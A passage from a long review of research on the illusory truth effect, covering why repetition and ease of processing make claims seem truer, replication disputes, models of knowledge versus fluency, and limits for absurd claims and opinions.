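To distinguish the ease account from the referential account, researchers have repeated something other than the claim itself. In 1985 Begg, Armour and Kerr found that mentioning a topic, such as the body temperature of hens, made people more inclined to believe a specific figure for it later. People could not have recognised the figure, because it was new to them.

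Unkelbach and Rom ran five experiments on their own theory. In the first three, judged truth depended on both the number and the coherence of a repeated statement's references. In the fourth, people also judged new statements to be truer if those statements shared references with ones they had already seen. The fifth tested conditions under which the theory predicts that repetition has no effect on judged truth, a prediction that makes the theory easier to refute than if it predicted an effect everywhere.

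A claim can also seem truer when people have not read it before but could infer it from statements they have read. If Anna is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol, Anna is taller than Carol. The same inference fails for friendship, because a friend of Anna's friend may not be Anna's friend. Zhou and Ding (2025) tested both kinds of relation in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*. Statements that followed from earlier ones seemed truer than new statements, and so did statements that people could reach only by a faulty inference. This is what one would expect if reading the earlier statements linked Anna and Carol in memory, whether or not the inference was valid.

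Contradictions are harder for the fluency account to explain. If people have read that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open, a statement that they sleep with their eyes closed repeats nearly every word, so it should be easy to read and seem truer. In *Hearing a Statement Now and Believing the Opposite Later* (2015), Garcia-Marques, Silva, Reber and Unkelbach found that people rated such contradictions as less true than new statements when tested within minutes, but as truer than new statements a week later. On the referential account, the contradiction at first clashes with a link that people still remember, but after a week they have forgotten the detail about the eyes and kept the connection between crocodiles and sleep. Bacon's results allow another explanation, though, since people who have forgotten the detail may mistake the contradiction for a repeat.

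### Whether repetition raises truth in particular

Good feelings do not seem to explain why repeated claims seem truer. The idea that they might rests on the fact that ease is pleasant and that people like things better after meeting them several times (the mere exposure effect), so a repeated statement may feel good and prompt the nicer answer, "true". Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues tested this with invented claims in a pleasant and an unpleasant version, such as that the divorce rate in Grenada is lower, or higher, than in the rest of Spain. On a scale of 0 to 100, students rated the truth of the pleasant versions at 54 on average and the unpleasant ones at 53. The researchers then used the same claims in the experiment with the old and new statements. In the control group, repetition raised the share of "true" answers by 28 percentage points for pleasant claims and 26 for unpleasant ones.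 The difference should have been larger if good feelings explained the effect.

Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, found that when they asked people about fakeness, repetition made both true and false statements seem more like fake news. A general drift towards pleasant answers can't explain this, because "fake" is not a pleasant answer. When they asked about falsehood without giving any setting, repeated statements seemed less false, as usual. The researchers conclude that people use repetition as a sign of whatever it usually goes with in a given setting.

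Repetition also changes judgments besides truth. Udry and Barber (2024) report in *The illusory truth effect*, a review of the research on misinformation, that repetition makes people more willing to share a headline and makes an unethical act seem less bad. Few experiments have asked the same people to judge both the truth and other qualities of the same statements, which is needed to compare the effects directly.

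Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, made that comparison with language models. They had four small models act as social media users and read five short news feeds, with one post appearing in all five. Each model then rated that post and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment, giving 336,000 ratings in all. Repetition raised Gemma-3-4b's truth ratings by 0.98 points, more than its ratings of importance (0.61), sentiment (0.70) or interest (0.08). Qwen2.5-7B's truth ratings rose by about the same amount, 1.01, but its importance ratings rose by 1.18, which looks like mere exposure. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose by only 0.10 while its other ratings fell. Repetition seems able to produce either pattern, depending on the system, so these results can't settle which one holds for people. The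 repeated post also stayed in each model's input, so the model couldn't forget where it came from.

### What each explanation leaves out

The recognition account is worst at explaining the results for statements from liars. People who recognised a statement and attributed it to someone they knew to be lying should have rated it as less true. The account also explains little about the results on hens' temperatures and faulty inferences, where the claims that came to seem truer were new to people, unless people wrongly thought they had met those claims before.

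Source forgetting explains why repeated statements from liars can seem true, but it predicts the wrong timing for the ordinary repetition effect. People remember best where they read a statement just after reading it, so if forgetting the source caused the effect, the rise in judged truth should be small at first and then grow. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, the rise was largest immediately and then shrank. Forgetting the source may matter more for claims that people had a reason to distrust than for trivia presented without a source.

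The fluency account can't explain on its own why a claim seems less true when it contradicts one heard minutes earlier, or why merely being told that a claim was repeated is enough to make it seem truer. People can also take ease as a sign of truth, falsehood or fake news, so the account needs a further theory of how they learn which meaning to apply. *Truth by Repetition* (Unkelbach, Koch and colleagues, 2019) reviews the explanations and uses the referential account to connect the others, which would make ease one of several consequences of coherent references.

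But ease of processing also raises judged truth without adding references in memory. People judge a statement truer when it is printed in a colour that stands out better from the background, though the colour adds nothing to what they remember about its subject. The referential account is also hard to test on a particular claim, because nobody can count the references in a person's memory beforehand. When repetition fails to raise judged truth, a defender can always say that the references were too few or didn't cohere. Unkelbach and Rom's fifth experiment avoids this by fixing the conditions in advance, but most studies don't.

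None of the four explanations accounts for why repetition seems to lower judged truth for some people. According to Calio and colleagues, Schnuerch and co-workers reanalyzed eight data sets in 2021 and concluded that these reversals are not just noise in the ratings. Perhaps these people take ease of processing, or the repetition itself, as a warning. Researchers can't yet identify them reliably. When Calio and colleagues tested 166 people twice, about a week apart, the size of a person's repetition effect in one session barely predicted its size in the other.

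## Ease of processing without repetition

Repetition does more than make a claim easier to process, so researchers have also tested the fluency account by making new claims easier to process in other ways. They have used print colour, photographs, rhymes, pronounceable names and concrete wording. Early studies reported an effect for each, but most of the effects are small, and other researchers could not reproduce some of them.

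### Colour contrast

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in colours that stood out clearly and others in fainter but still readable colours. Students judged the clear statements true more often than chance, and the fainter ones about as often as chance. The experiment didn't repeat any statements, so an earlier reading couldn't explain the difference.

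Reber and Schwarz tested 229 students on 32 statements, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The easy-to-read statements appeared in blue or red, and the fainter ones in green, yellow or light blue. Because the colours differed in hue as well as readability, students may have reacted to the colours themselves. Later experiments avoided this problem by using strong and pale versions of the same blue and red.

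The size of the effect varies widely between studies. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, give an effect size of 0.13 for Reber and Schwarz's result, about a quarter of the average effect of repetition in the 2010 meta-analysis. Parks and Toth made statements harder to read by changing the font and found no overall effect on judged truth. But in a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach found effects of 1.09 to 1.65 for colour contrast, far above the average for repetition.

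Some of this variation may come from people's moods and past experience. Koch and Forgas found that a bad mood removed the effect of contrast. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, found that people relied more on readability after feedback that their earlier judgments based on it were correct.

It is odd that people treat readable print as a sign of truth, since the print has no bearing on whether, for example, Osorno is in Chile. Reber and Schwarz suggested that clear print makes a statement feel familiar, and that people take familiar statements to be probably true. Parks and Toth's results fit this explanation, since people rated statements as truer when they seemed more familiar. But that is only a correlation, and a statement could seem familiar because it seems true.

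### When ease comes as a surprise

People may notice ease mainly when they don't expect it. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, compare this to lifting a barbell. Someone who expects a heavy barbell hardly thinks about the weight if it is heavy, but notices at once if the barbell is a plastic dummy. They argue that a change in ease affects judgment more than the level of ease does, because a change is easier to detect and may mean that something in the situation has changed.

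Whittlesea and Williams found the first evidence for this idea in a memory experiment. They had people read real and made-up words aloud and say which ones they had already seen. People wrongly recognised made-up words like "phrawg", which sounds like "frog", more often than real words, even though they processed the made-up words more slowly. The spelling led people to expect difficulty, so the familiar sound surprised them.

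Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2007), in *Discrepant fluency increases subjective truth*, applied the idea to claims. They showed people a series of statements in high or low contrast, followed by one in the same or the opposite contrast. People rated high-contrast statements as truer than low-contrast ones only when the contrast had just changed. Silva and colleagues put the effect at 0.51, four times its size in the original experiment. On this account, the woman with the radio would have reacted less to the difficulty of the sentence about AI than to the increase in difficulty from the sentences before it.

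Surprise seems to change what people conclude from ease, not how easy the task feels. Hansen and Wänke gave people four tasks that grew steadily harder or easier, then had them think of two or eight arguments about allowing internet voting. People found two arguments easy to produce whether or not they had expected an easy task. People who thought of two arguments in favour liked the idea more than those who thought of eight, but only when the ease or difficulty was unexpected.

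Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce the result for claims in two online experiments, one of them preregistered. They varied how many statements in a row had high or low contrast before a switch, and in one condition they also added a step to calibrate the colours. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they rated them no truer, whether or not the contrast had just changed. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

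Two null results can't rule out an effect as small as 0.13, which even a fairly large experiment will often miss. They are stronger evidence against the discrepancy account, because an effect of 0.51 should be much easier to detect. But people may have read the clear statements faster without feeling any difference, since reading speed measures ease only indirectly.

### Photographs that prove nothing

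In 2012 Newman and colleagues asked people whether trivia claims were true and showed photographs beside some of them. For example, the claim that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches appeared with a photograph of a bowl of macadamia nuts, which gave no evidence about their ancestry. People called claims true more often when they came with a photograph, an effect the researchers named "truthiness".

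They also asked people to judge claims about celebrities, with and without a photograph of the celebrity at work. One group judged the claim "This person is alive" and another judged "This person is dead". A photograph made both groups more likely to call their claim true, which suggests that people weren't simply taking it as evidence that the celebrity was alive.

King-Nyberg (2025) reviews these experiments in *The Photo-Truthiness Effect* and favours the explanation that a photograph makes a claim easier to process by helping people picture its subject and bringing related ideas to mind. Zhang and colleagues tested this with claims such as that the price of shrimp would increase more than the price of roses over three months. People accepted the claims more often with a photograph of the first item and less often with a photograph of the second, presumably because the second photograph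 drew attention away from the item the claim was about.

Photographs have less influence when people already know a lot about the subject. Abed and colleagues found that photographs affected judgments about little-known people more than judgments about the participants themselves or their close friends. Photographs also seem to affect judgments only when each person judges some claims with them and some without. Newman and colleagues found no effect when one group saw a related photograph with every claim and another group saw none, although an effect this small is hard to detect between separate groups.

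Claims tend to seem truer when they come with a photograph, with a typical effect size of about 0.2. King-Nyberg's thesis reports six preregistered experiments, and the first three had a combined effect size of 0.24. In the fourth, people called 66% of claims true when the claims came with a photograph and 63% when they did not. The fifth found no reliable effect, which King-Nyberg attributes to a sample too small to detect one dependably. The effect varied considerably between photographs, and some made their claims seem less true.

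Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, found no effect of photographs in three experiments with Norwegian and German students. In the first, 87 students rated the truth of statements on a six-point scale, averaging 4.06 with a photograph and 4.04 without. The differences in the other two were 0.03 and 0.05. All three differences were in the expected direction, and the samples were planned to detect moderate effects, so the experiments could easily have missed an effect of 0.2. The source of a statement mattered far more. In the first experiment, ratings averaged 4.36 for statements from an expert source such as a university, 4.06 for those with no source and 3.73 for those from a layperson.

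King-Nyberg's fourth experiment also bears on the discrepancy account. Half of the participants had read every claim a few minutes before judging it, and they called 73% of the claims true. The other half saw every claim for the first time and called 56% true. Wänke and Hansen cite a 2009 experiment in which repeated statements seemed truer only when they were mixed with new ones. In King-Nyberg's experiment, repetition had a large effect even though nobody judged such a mixture. The groups differed in other ways, such as whether photographs were on the screen during judgment, but these are unlikely to explain a gap of 17 percentage points, because a photograph added only three.

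### Rhyme, names and wording

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found in 2000 that people judged aphorisms more accurate when they rhymed, according to *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of 40 articles. "An apple a day keeps the doctor away" is easier to say and remember than "an apple a day prevents illness". But rhyme also makes a sentence sound like a proverb, and people may believe proverbs because they assume that others have found them to be true. The result therefore fits the fluency account but is not strong evidence for it.

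Newman and colleagues reported in 2014 that people were more inclined to believe claims associated with easily pronounced names. Schwarz et al. (2021), in a review of fluency research, attribute this to trust, because an easily pronounced name feels familiar and a familiar person seems more credible. They apply the same explanation to speakers whose accents are easy to understand and to recordings with good sound.

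In the best-known finding about names, Song and Schwarz reported in 2009 that people thought food additives were more dangerous if their names were hard to pronounce. Bahník and Vranka reproduced this result in 2017 with the original names but not with new ones, which suggests that something peculiar to the original list caused it. Schwarz et al. object that some of the new names were misspelled names of existing medicines, so they may have stayed familiar despite being hard to pronounce. They add that the effect of a name depends on the other names in the list. Both points are reasonable, but they make the claim about names harder to test, because any failure to reproduce the effect can be blamed on the list.

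The effect of concrete wording has the worst replication record. Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people find a statement truer when its wording is concrete, describing something an observer could see ("Anna hit Ben"), than when it is abstract ("Anna is aggressive"). Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons tried to reproduce this in 2019, in a registered report of two experiments that Hansen helped plan. Neither experiment found an effect larger than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

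Henderson's doctoral thesis, *Dispelling illusions of truth* (2021), which includes the replication, concludes that there is considerable reason to doubt the effect of concrete wording and some reason to doubt other effects that depend on subtle features of presentation. The second conclusion is weaker, because the failure to replicate the wording effect gives little direct evidence about photographs, for which King-Nyberg's preregistered experiments mostly did find an effect. But the failure does suggest that published results in this area are too favourable, especially those from a single team.

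### Is repetition stronger, or just easier?

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, tested repetition and colour contrast together. They used the standard two-stage procedure, except that the 28 old statements returned as paraphrases, mixed with 28 new ones. For example, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" became "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys". The paraphrases repeated the meaning of a sentence but not its appearance. Half of the old statements and half of the new ones were shown in high contrast, and the rest in low contrast.

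The table shows how much each source of ease raised judged truth in experiments that also tested repetition. All of them used six-point scales.

| Experiment | Other source of ease | Rise from that source | Rise from repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogel and colleagues, first | High contrast | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Vogel and colleagues, second | High contrast | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Nadarevic and colleagues, second | Photograph | 0.03 | 0.17 |
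| Nadarevic and colleagues, third | Photograph | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Contrast and photographs had less than a third of the effect that repetition had. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people use the kind of ease that is relevant to the judgment they are making. Whether a claim is true depends on its meaning, so people rely on how easy the claim is to understand and mostly ignore how easy it is to see.

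But contrast may have a smaller effect than repetition because darker letters make a statement only a little easier to process, while reading it a second time makes it much easier. A single feeling of ease could then explain all the results in the table, without people treating the two kinds of ease differently. A reviewer of the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues pointed out that nobody had first adjusted the print and the repetition until they felt equally easy.

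Vogel and colleagues offer a partial answer, because they also asked people how pretty the statements looked. In the first experiment, high contrast raised these ratings by a point and repetition had no effect on them. In the second, people saw each statement for five seconds and only then learned whether to judge its truth or its looks, so they had to take in both. High contrast raised prettiness ratings by 1.28 points and repetition raised them by 0.16. If contrast had a smaller effect on truth judgments only because it produced less ease than repetition, it should have had a smaller effect on prettiness too.

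This rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which one feeling of ease is all that affects both judgments. Ease could still affect both alongside other factors. Faint letters on a background of nearly the same colour may look ugly however easily people read them, and repetition may make claims seem truer through memory as well as ease. Silva and colleagues provide better evidence that people can distinguish clear print from repetition as sources of ease. After training in which clear print was paired with false statements, people took clear print as a sign of falsehood but still took repetition as a sign of truth.

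Matching contrast and repetition for ease of processing would be difficult. For contrast to have as strong an effect as repetition, an experimenter would probably have to use very faint print, which people would notice. Schwarz et al. report that difficulty stops affecting people's judgments once they realise that a hard-to-read font is causing it. Reading times are not a good way to match the two either because, as Vogel and colleagues note, they combine the time taken to see the words with the time taken to understand them.

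These doubts also affect the dispute over why repetition makes claims more believable. The effect of clear print was used as an objection to the referential account, but that objection is much weaker if Aktepe and Heck are right that contrast does little or nothing. The effect of photographs can't replace it, because photographs bring related ideas to mind, and a defender of the referential account could count those ideas as extra references.

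## What repetition does to claims people know to be false

Most experiments on repetition use trivia that people know little about, such as the name for the area between the eyebrows. For decades, researchers assumed that repetition made only claims like these seem truer. Dechêne and colleagues wrote in their 2010 meta-analysis that people have to be uncertain about a statement for repetition to have this effect, because otherwise they judge it by what they know. If this is right, hearing every day that a camel's hump stores water would not make the claim more believable to a zoologist.

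### Repeating a known falsehood

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this assumption with the standard two-stage procedure, but half of their statements, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", concerned things that most people know. They determined what counted as known from an earlier sample's answers and from a test in which each participant saw the true and false versions together and picked the correct one.

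Repetition made false statements seem truer to people, whether or not they knew the statements were false. For example, people rated the claim that the Minotaur was the one-eyed giant of Greek mythology as truer if they had already read it, even when they later showed that they knew the giant was a Cyclops.

Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020) reports that the effect occurs in children as young as five, whatever they already know. Older adults may be better protected, perhaps because they have had more time to build up knowledge. Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017), in *Competing cues*, found that older adults relied on what they knew when a repeated statement contradicted it.

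### Two models of what people consult first

To find out why knowledge had not protected people, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues compared two probability trees. In both, K is the chance that a person remembers the relevant fact, F the chance that she relies on how easily she processes the statement, and G the chance that she guesses "true".

The knowledge-first model assumes that people rely on ease only when they do not remember the relevant fact. With probability K, a person remembers the fact and answers correctly, however easy the claim feels. A person who does not remember it relies on ease with probability F and answers "true". Otherwise the person guesses, answering "true" with probability G and "false" with probability 1 − G.

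Fluency first
├─ F      relies on ease                   → "true"
└─ 1 − F  does not
   ├─ K      remembers the fact            → correct answer
   └─ 1 − K  does not remember it
      ├─ G      guesses                    → "true"
      └─ 1 − G  guesses                    → "false"
```

For a false statement, the trees give different chances of answering "true":

Knowledge first: P("true") = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

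Fluency first: P("true") = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

For a true statement, they give the same formula:

P("true") = 1 − (1 − K) × (1 − F) × (1 − G)

A person calls a true statement false only if she doesn't remember the fact, doesn't rely on how easily she processes the statement, and guesses wrong, and the order of these steps makes no difference.

As an invented example, suppose people guess "true" 40% of the time and rely on ease for 10% of new statements and 30% of repeated ones. Also suppose they remember the relevant fact 90% of the time for known statements and never for unknown ones.

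| Kind of statement | Knowledge first: new → repeated | Fluency first: new → repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, true or false | 46% → 58% | 46% → 58% |
| Known to be true | 95% → 96% | 95% → 96% |
| Known to be false | 5% → 6% | 14% → 33% |

Only the last row can distinguish between the models. If people consult their knowledge first, repetition should hardly affect how true a claim seems when they know it is false, but if they rely first on how easy the claim is to process, repetition should affect it at least as much as a claim whose truth they don't know.

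In a 2015 study, the fluency-first model fit people's answers well and the knowledge-first model did not, which supports the view that people often don't check a claim that feels right.

### The case for knowledge first

Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that the 2015 comparison was unfair to the knowledge-first model. In that model, ease (F) and guessing (G) affect the answers only through F + (1 − F) × G. This equals 0.46 when F is 0.1 and G is 0.4, but also when F is 0.4 and G is 0.1, and no set of answers can distinguish the two cases. Shechter and Klauer therefore replaced F and G with a single probability and added another for the extra ease that comes from repetition.

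They also dropped the assumption that people remember the relevant fact equally often for true and false statements. Someone who reads that nocturnal desert animals sleep during the day can match the sentence directly to what she remembers. If she reads that they sleep at night, the sentence is less likely to remind her of the fact, and she also has to notice the contradiction.

Shechter and Klauer then reanalysed seven data sets from six earlier papers. With the original models, fluency first usually fit better. With the revised models, neither clearly fit better, which means that much of the apparent advantage of fluency first had come from how the rival model was set up.

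For a sharper test, Shechter and Klauer wrote 120 sets of three similar statements, one true, one false but plausible, and one absurd. In an online experiment, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were and then judged 120 as true or false. Repetition had an effect size of 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for absurd ones. The revised knowledge-first model fit these results, but the fluency-first model did not, even when they allowed for absurd statements being harder to process and less affected by repetition.

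In a second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg, Germany, read either a helpful clue or an irrelevant fact before each statement. For example, the helpful clue for the false statement that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Helpful clues made students much better at telling true statements from false ones. But the effect of repetition was no smaller after a helpful clue, although one would expect it to shrink if knowledge takes priority.

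The knowledge-first model fit the second experiment better than the fluency-first model did, but its predictions still differed from the data by more than chance would explain. Both models predicted that repetition would affect false statements more than true ones, but the effect size was 0.50 for true statements and 0.14 for false ones. The second experiment is therefore good evidence against the fluency-first model but weak evidence for the knowledge-first model.

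Shechter and Klauer have a good explanation for why their results differ from the 2015 results. The 2015 researchers counted a falsehood as known if 60% of a previous sample had answered correctly, so many participants may not have known the answer. The 2015 test of individual knowledge was also easier than the main task, because it showed people both versions of a statement. A person might pick "Cyclops" over "Minotaur" when she sees both, yet not think of the Cyclops when she reads about the Minotaur alone.

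A 2018 experiment by Unkelbach and Greifeneder is harder to reconcile with the idea that people consult their knowledge first. Participants received advice on whether each statement was true from an adviser described as anywhere from 50% to 100% accurate. They followed more accurate advisers more often, but repetition raised judged truth by about the same amount at every accuracy level, including 100%. Anyone who fully believed that the adviser was always right had no need to rely on how easy a statement was to process. But participants may not have believed it, and being told an answer is different from knowing it.

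### Square Earths and false headlines

The falsehoods in the 2015 experiments were plausible enough that people judged them true about 40% of the time, even when the researchers counted only people who could later identify the correct answer. In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) tested repetition on statements that almost nobody believes. The 409 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), having read half of them a few minutes earlier.

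| Kind of statement | Example | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | The earth is a perfect square | 1.11 | 1.13 |
| False trivia | Angel Falls is located in Brazil | 3.39 | 3.77 |
| True trivia | Billy the Kid's last name was Bonney | 3.79 | 4.12 |
| Obviously true | There are more than fifty stars in the universe | 5.66 | 5.59 |

Repetition raised the ratings of trivia but had no reliable effect on the absurd or obvious statements. The experiment included only four absurd statements, so each person rated two repeated ones and two new ones.

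Repetition did affect fabricated political headlines, which people mostly disbelieve. In the next experiment, 949 people looked at real and fabricated headlines laid out as Facebook posts and said whether they would share them. They then rated the accuracy of these headlines and new ones on a four-point scale, where 1 meant "not at all accurate" and 2 "not very accurate". Fabricated headlines averaged 1.65 when new and 1.77 when repeated. The number of people whose average rating was on the accurate side of the scale was 38 for new fabricated headlines and 73 for repeated ones.

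Repetition raised the ratings even of headlines that went against a person's politics, and of headlines that had first appeared with Facebook's label saying that fact-checkers disputed them. The label lowered ratings about as much as one earlier exposure raised them. In a third experiment, people returned a week later and rated fabricated headlines at 1.60 if they were new, 1.66 if seen once before and 1.70 if seen twice.

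Pennycook and colleagues concluded that repetition makes a claim more believable unless the claim is extremely implausible. But the average accuracy rating for repeated headlines was still below "not very accurate", so most people continued to reject them.

### Why a missing effect can mislead

In 2019, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook proposed another explanation for why repetition had not changed how people judged absurd statements. They assumed that people have a hidden degree of belief in a claim and answer "true" if it is above some threshold. Repetition could strengthen belief equally for every claim and still change very few answers about absurd ones, because belief in those starts far below the threshold.

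For example, suppose that people call a claim true when their hidden belief in it exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that this belief follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that repetition adds 0.2 to it. If the average belief in an ambiguous claim is exactly at the threshold, repetition raises the share of people who call it true from 50% to 58%. If the average belief in an absurd claim is two units below the threshold, the same increase raises the share only from 2.3% to 3.6%.

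Psychologists call this a floor effect, because answers are already so close to the bottom of the scale that a real difference hardly shows. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, an experiment would need about 600 independent answers each for new and repeated statements for the ambiguous claim, and about 2,600 each for the absurd claim. A rating scale has the same problem, since a person who becomes slightly less certain that the Earth isn't square will probably still choose 1.

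Fazio, Rand and Pennycook used simulations to work out how to test whether repetition strengthens underlying belief equally for all statements. A plot of the effect of repetition against the share of people who called each statement true should form a hump. The hump should peak at 50% if underlying belief rises equally for all statements, below 50% if implausible statements gain more, and above 50% if plausible ones do.

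In one study, 503 people judged 80 statements ranging from absurd to obvious. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers from 48% to 52%, and the effect peaked for statements that 53% of people called true. The margin of error for that peak ran from 49% to 59%, so the result is consistent with repetition increasing belief equally for all statements, which would put the peak near 50%.

It is also consistent with a moderately unequal one, and the position of the peak is weak evidence about absurd claims, because both theories predict that answers to them will barely change. The researchers note that they averaged over people who may have disagreed about which statements were absurd.

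The floor effect also weakens the evidence from Shechter and Klauer's first experiment. Their participants could answer only "true" or "false", and hardly anyone should call an absurd statement true. If repetition raised perceived truth equally for all statements on a hidden scale, it would still have increased "true" answers less for absurd statements, even if nobody consulted their knowledge first. Their analysis rejected several tree models in which fluency comes first, but it did not test this possibility because those models have no hidden scale.

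### Five repetitions and a finer scale

Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, tried to avoid the floor effect by using more repetition and a finer scale. They took the 16 least plausible statements from the 2019 experiment, including that elephants run faster than cheetahs and that Benjamin Franklin lived 150 years. Americans recruited online saw eight of these five times each and rated how interesting they were. They then rated the truth of all 16 on a scale from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true).

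The 232 people in the analysis rated new statements −43.57 on average and repeated ones −41.21. The difference of 2.36 points, an effect size of 0.28, was statistically clear. Repetition made the statements seem slightly less false, but still very far from true. The experiment added repetitions and used a finer scale at the same time, so it can't show which change revealed the effect.

About 53% of people rated the repeated statements as truer on average than the new ones, 28% rated them as less true, and 19% gave the repeated and new statements the same average rating. The last group averaged −49.7 for both, so even a 100-point scale left them almost no room to show a lower rating or a small rise.

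Lacassagne and colleagues suggest that people in the 28% may have taken familiarity as a sign of falsehood. They report that this group's scores were significantly below zero, but this proves little, because they selected the group for its negative scores. With only eight statements of each kind, some people will score below zero by chance.

The result refutes the idea that repetition has no effect on highly implausible claims. It doesn't establish that the effect is equally strong at every level of plausibility, because nobody knows how ratings near the end of a scale correspond to underlying belief. The 16 statements also weren't equally absurd, since up to 20% of people in earlier research had called some of them true.

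### Conspiracy theories and opinions

Conspiracy theories often contradict what people think they know about the world, but few are as easy to dismiss as the claim that the Earth is square. *Repetition could increase the perceived truth of conspiracy theories* (Béna, Rihet and colleagues, 2023) found that repetition made conspiracy statements seem truer, though by less than it did for uncertain factual statements. *You won't believe it!* (Bena, Rouard and Corneille, 2023) found that people also judged claims truer after seeing them in clickbait headlines, but the increase was smaller than for ordinary statements.

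The clickbait experiments also tested whether the gain was smaller because people remembered that a claim came from a clickbait headline or because the claim itself seemed implausible. The results favoured implausibility, so people who forget where they read such a claim may still resist it if it sounds unlikely to them.

The evidence on opinions is mixed. In 1989, Arkes and colleagues had people rate opinions, such as the view that competition in schools is bad for young children, and concluded that repetition made opinions as well as factual claims seem truer. *That's just like, your opinion, man* points out that the key result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and that the 1989 paper did not test opinions separately. About 55 articles have nonetheless cited the 1989 paper as evidence that the effect extends to opinions.

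The same paper reports new experiments in which people first sorted statements into facts and opinions by their wording, then rated how truthful each was from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, 181 people gave false factual statements an average rating of 3.84 when new and 4.33 when repeated. Opinions, such as that the refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s, averaged 3.99 when new and 3.93 when repeated. In the second experiment, 185 people rated social and political opinions, such as that the death penalty is among the best deterrents for violent crime. These averaged 4.14 when new and 4.18 when repeated.

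In the first experiment, the repeated opinions that people had correctly sorted as opinions averaged 3.78, significantly below the new opinions. This is not a fair test of whether the effect of repetition reversed, because the repeated set excluded statements that a participant had mistaken for facts, while the new set still contained statements that the participant might have mistaken for facts if asked to sort them.

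Another weakness is that the researchers did not rotate the statements between old and new, so a difference between the two sets could hide or mimic an effect of repetition. However, a pilot study had found that the two sets of social and political opinions started with almost equal ratings. Sorting may also have reduced the effect by making people notice that a statement was only someone's view. The experiments suggest that repetition has little effect when people recognise a statement as an opinion, but they do not suggest the same for opinions in general.

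### How far repetition can carry an absurd claim

Repetition alone seems unable to make people believe a claim they find absurd. In the experiment with elephants and cheetahs, five showings moved the average truth rating about one eighteenth of the way from its starting point to the middle of the scale. Many more showings would probably not bring it to the middle, since Hassan and Barber found that truth ratings of trivia rose most at the second encounter.

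The threshold model gives a rough idea of the limit. If many showings together add 0.4 to hidden belief, twice as much as the single showing in the earlier example, the share of people who call the absurd claim true rises from 2.3% to 5.5%. Even a full unit would raise the share to only 16%. Claims that are merely doubtful can gain more. For a claim that starts one unit below the threshold, a gain of 0.4 raises the share from 16% to 27%.

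These figures are averages, and a few extra believers can matter when millions of people see a claim. The figures also rest on the assumption that everyone starts with roughly the same knowledge. A claim that is absurd to most people may be only doubtful to someone who knows little about the subject, and repetition will change their answer more.

Judging whether a claim is true on first seeing it largely prevents repetition from making it seem truer, and this holds for news headlines too. In two experiments from *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, people who first rated how interesting headlines were later rated them as more accurate than new ones, while people who first rated how truthful they were did not. People may therefore resist repetition better if they use their knowledge when they first see a claim.

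A higher accuracy rating may also have little effect on what people do. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, false anti-vaccine headlines averaged 2.18 for accuracy after one exposure and 2.56 after several, but repetition didn't change people's intentions to get vaccinated. However, *Illusory implications* argues that incidental exposure can produce real beliefs, because it makes people more inclined to accept new claims that follow from the ones they saw.

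The woman who laughed at the claim about AI takeover might find it as absurd as a square Earth, or she might only find it doubtful. We can't tell which from her laugh, and the difference largely determines how much repetition could change her answer. If she finds the claim absurd, she will probably keep rejecting it however often she hears it, unless she also hears a reason to think it could happen.

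## Whether ease of processing is a good sign of truth

Researchers who study repetition usually repeat as many false statements as true ones, so that familiarity doesn't help people tell which are true. In that setting, it is fair to call the tendency to believe familiar claims an illusion. But if people repeat true claims more often than false ones in everyday life, a listener who leans towards familiar claims will be right more often than one who guesses.

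### Cues and their surroundings

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model in the 1950s to describe how people judge things they cannot observe directly. Unkelbach and Greifeneder's *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making* applies the model to fluency and explains it using depth perception. The eye receives a flat image, so people infer distance from cues such as overlap and texture. An object that hides part of another is always nearer. Distant gravel looks finer than gravel underfoot, but texture is a less reliable cue than overlap because some gravel really is finer.

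Cue validity is how closely a cue correlates, in a given environment, with what a person uses it to judge. Cue use is how much weight the person gives the cue. People judge well when the weight matches the validity. Unkelbach and Greifeneder think "bias" is the right word when the two don't match, as when investors rate a share more highly because the company's name is easy to pronounce.

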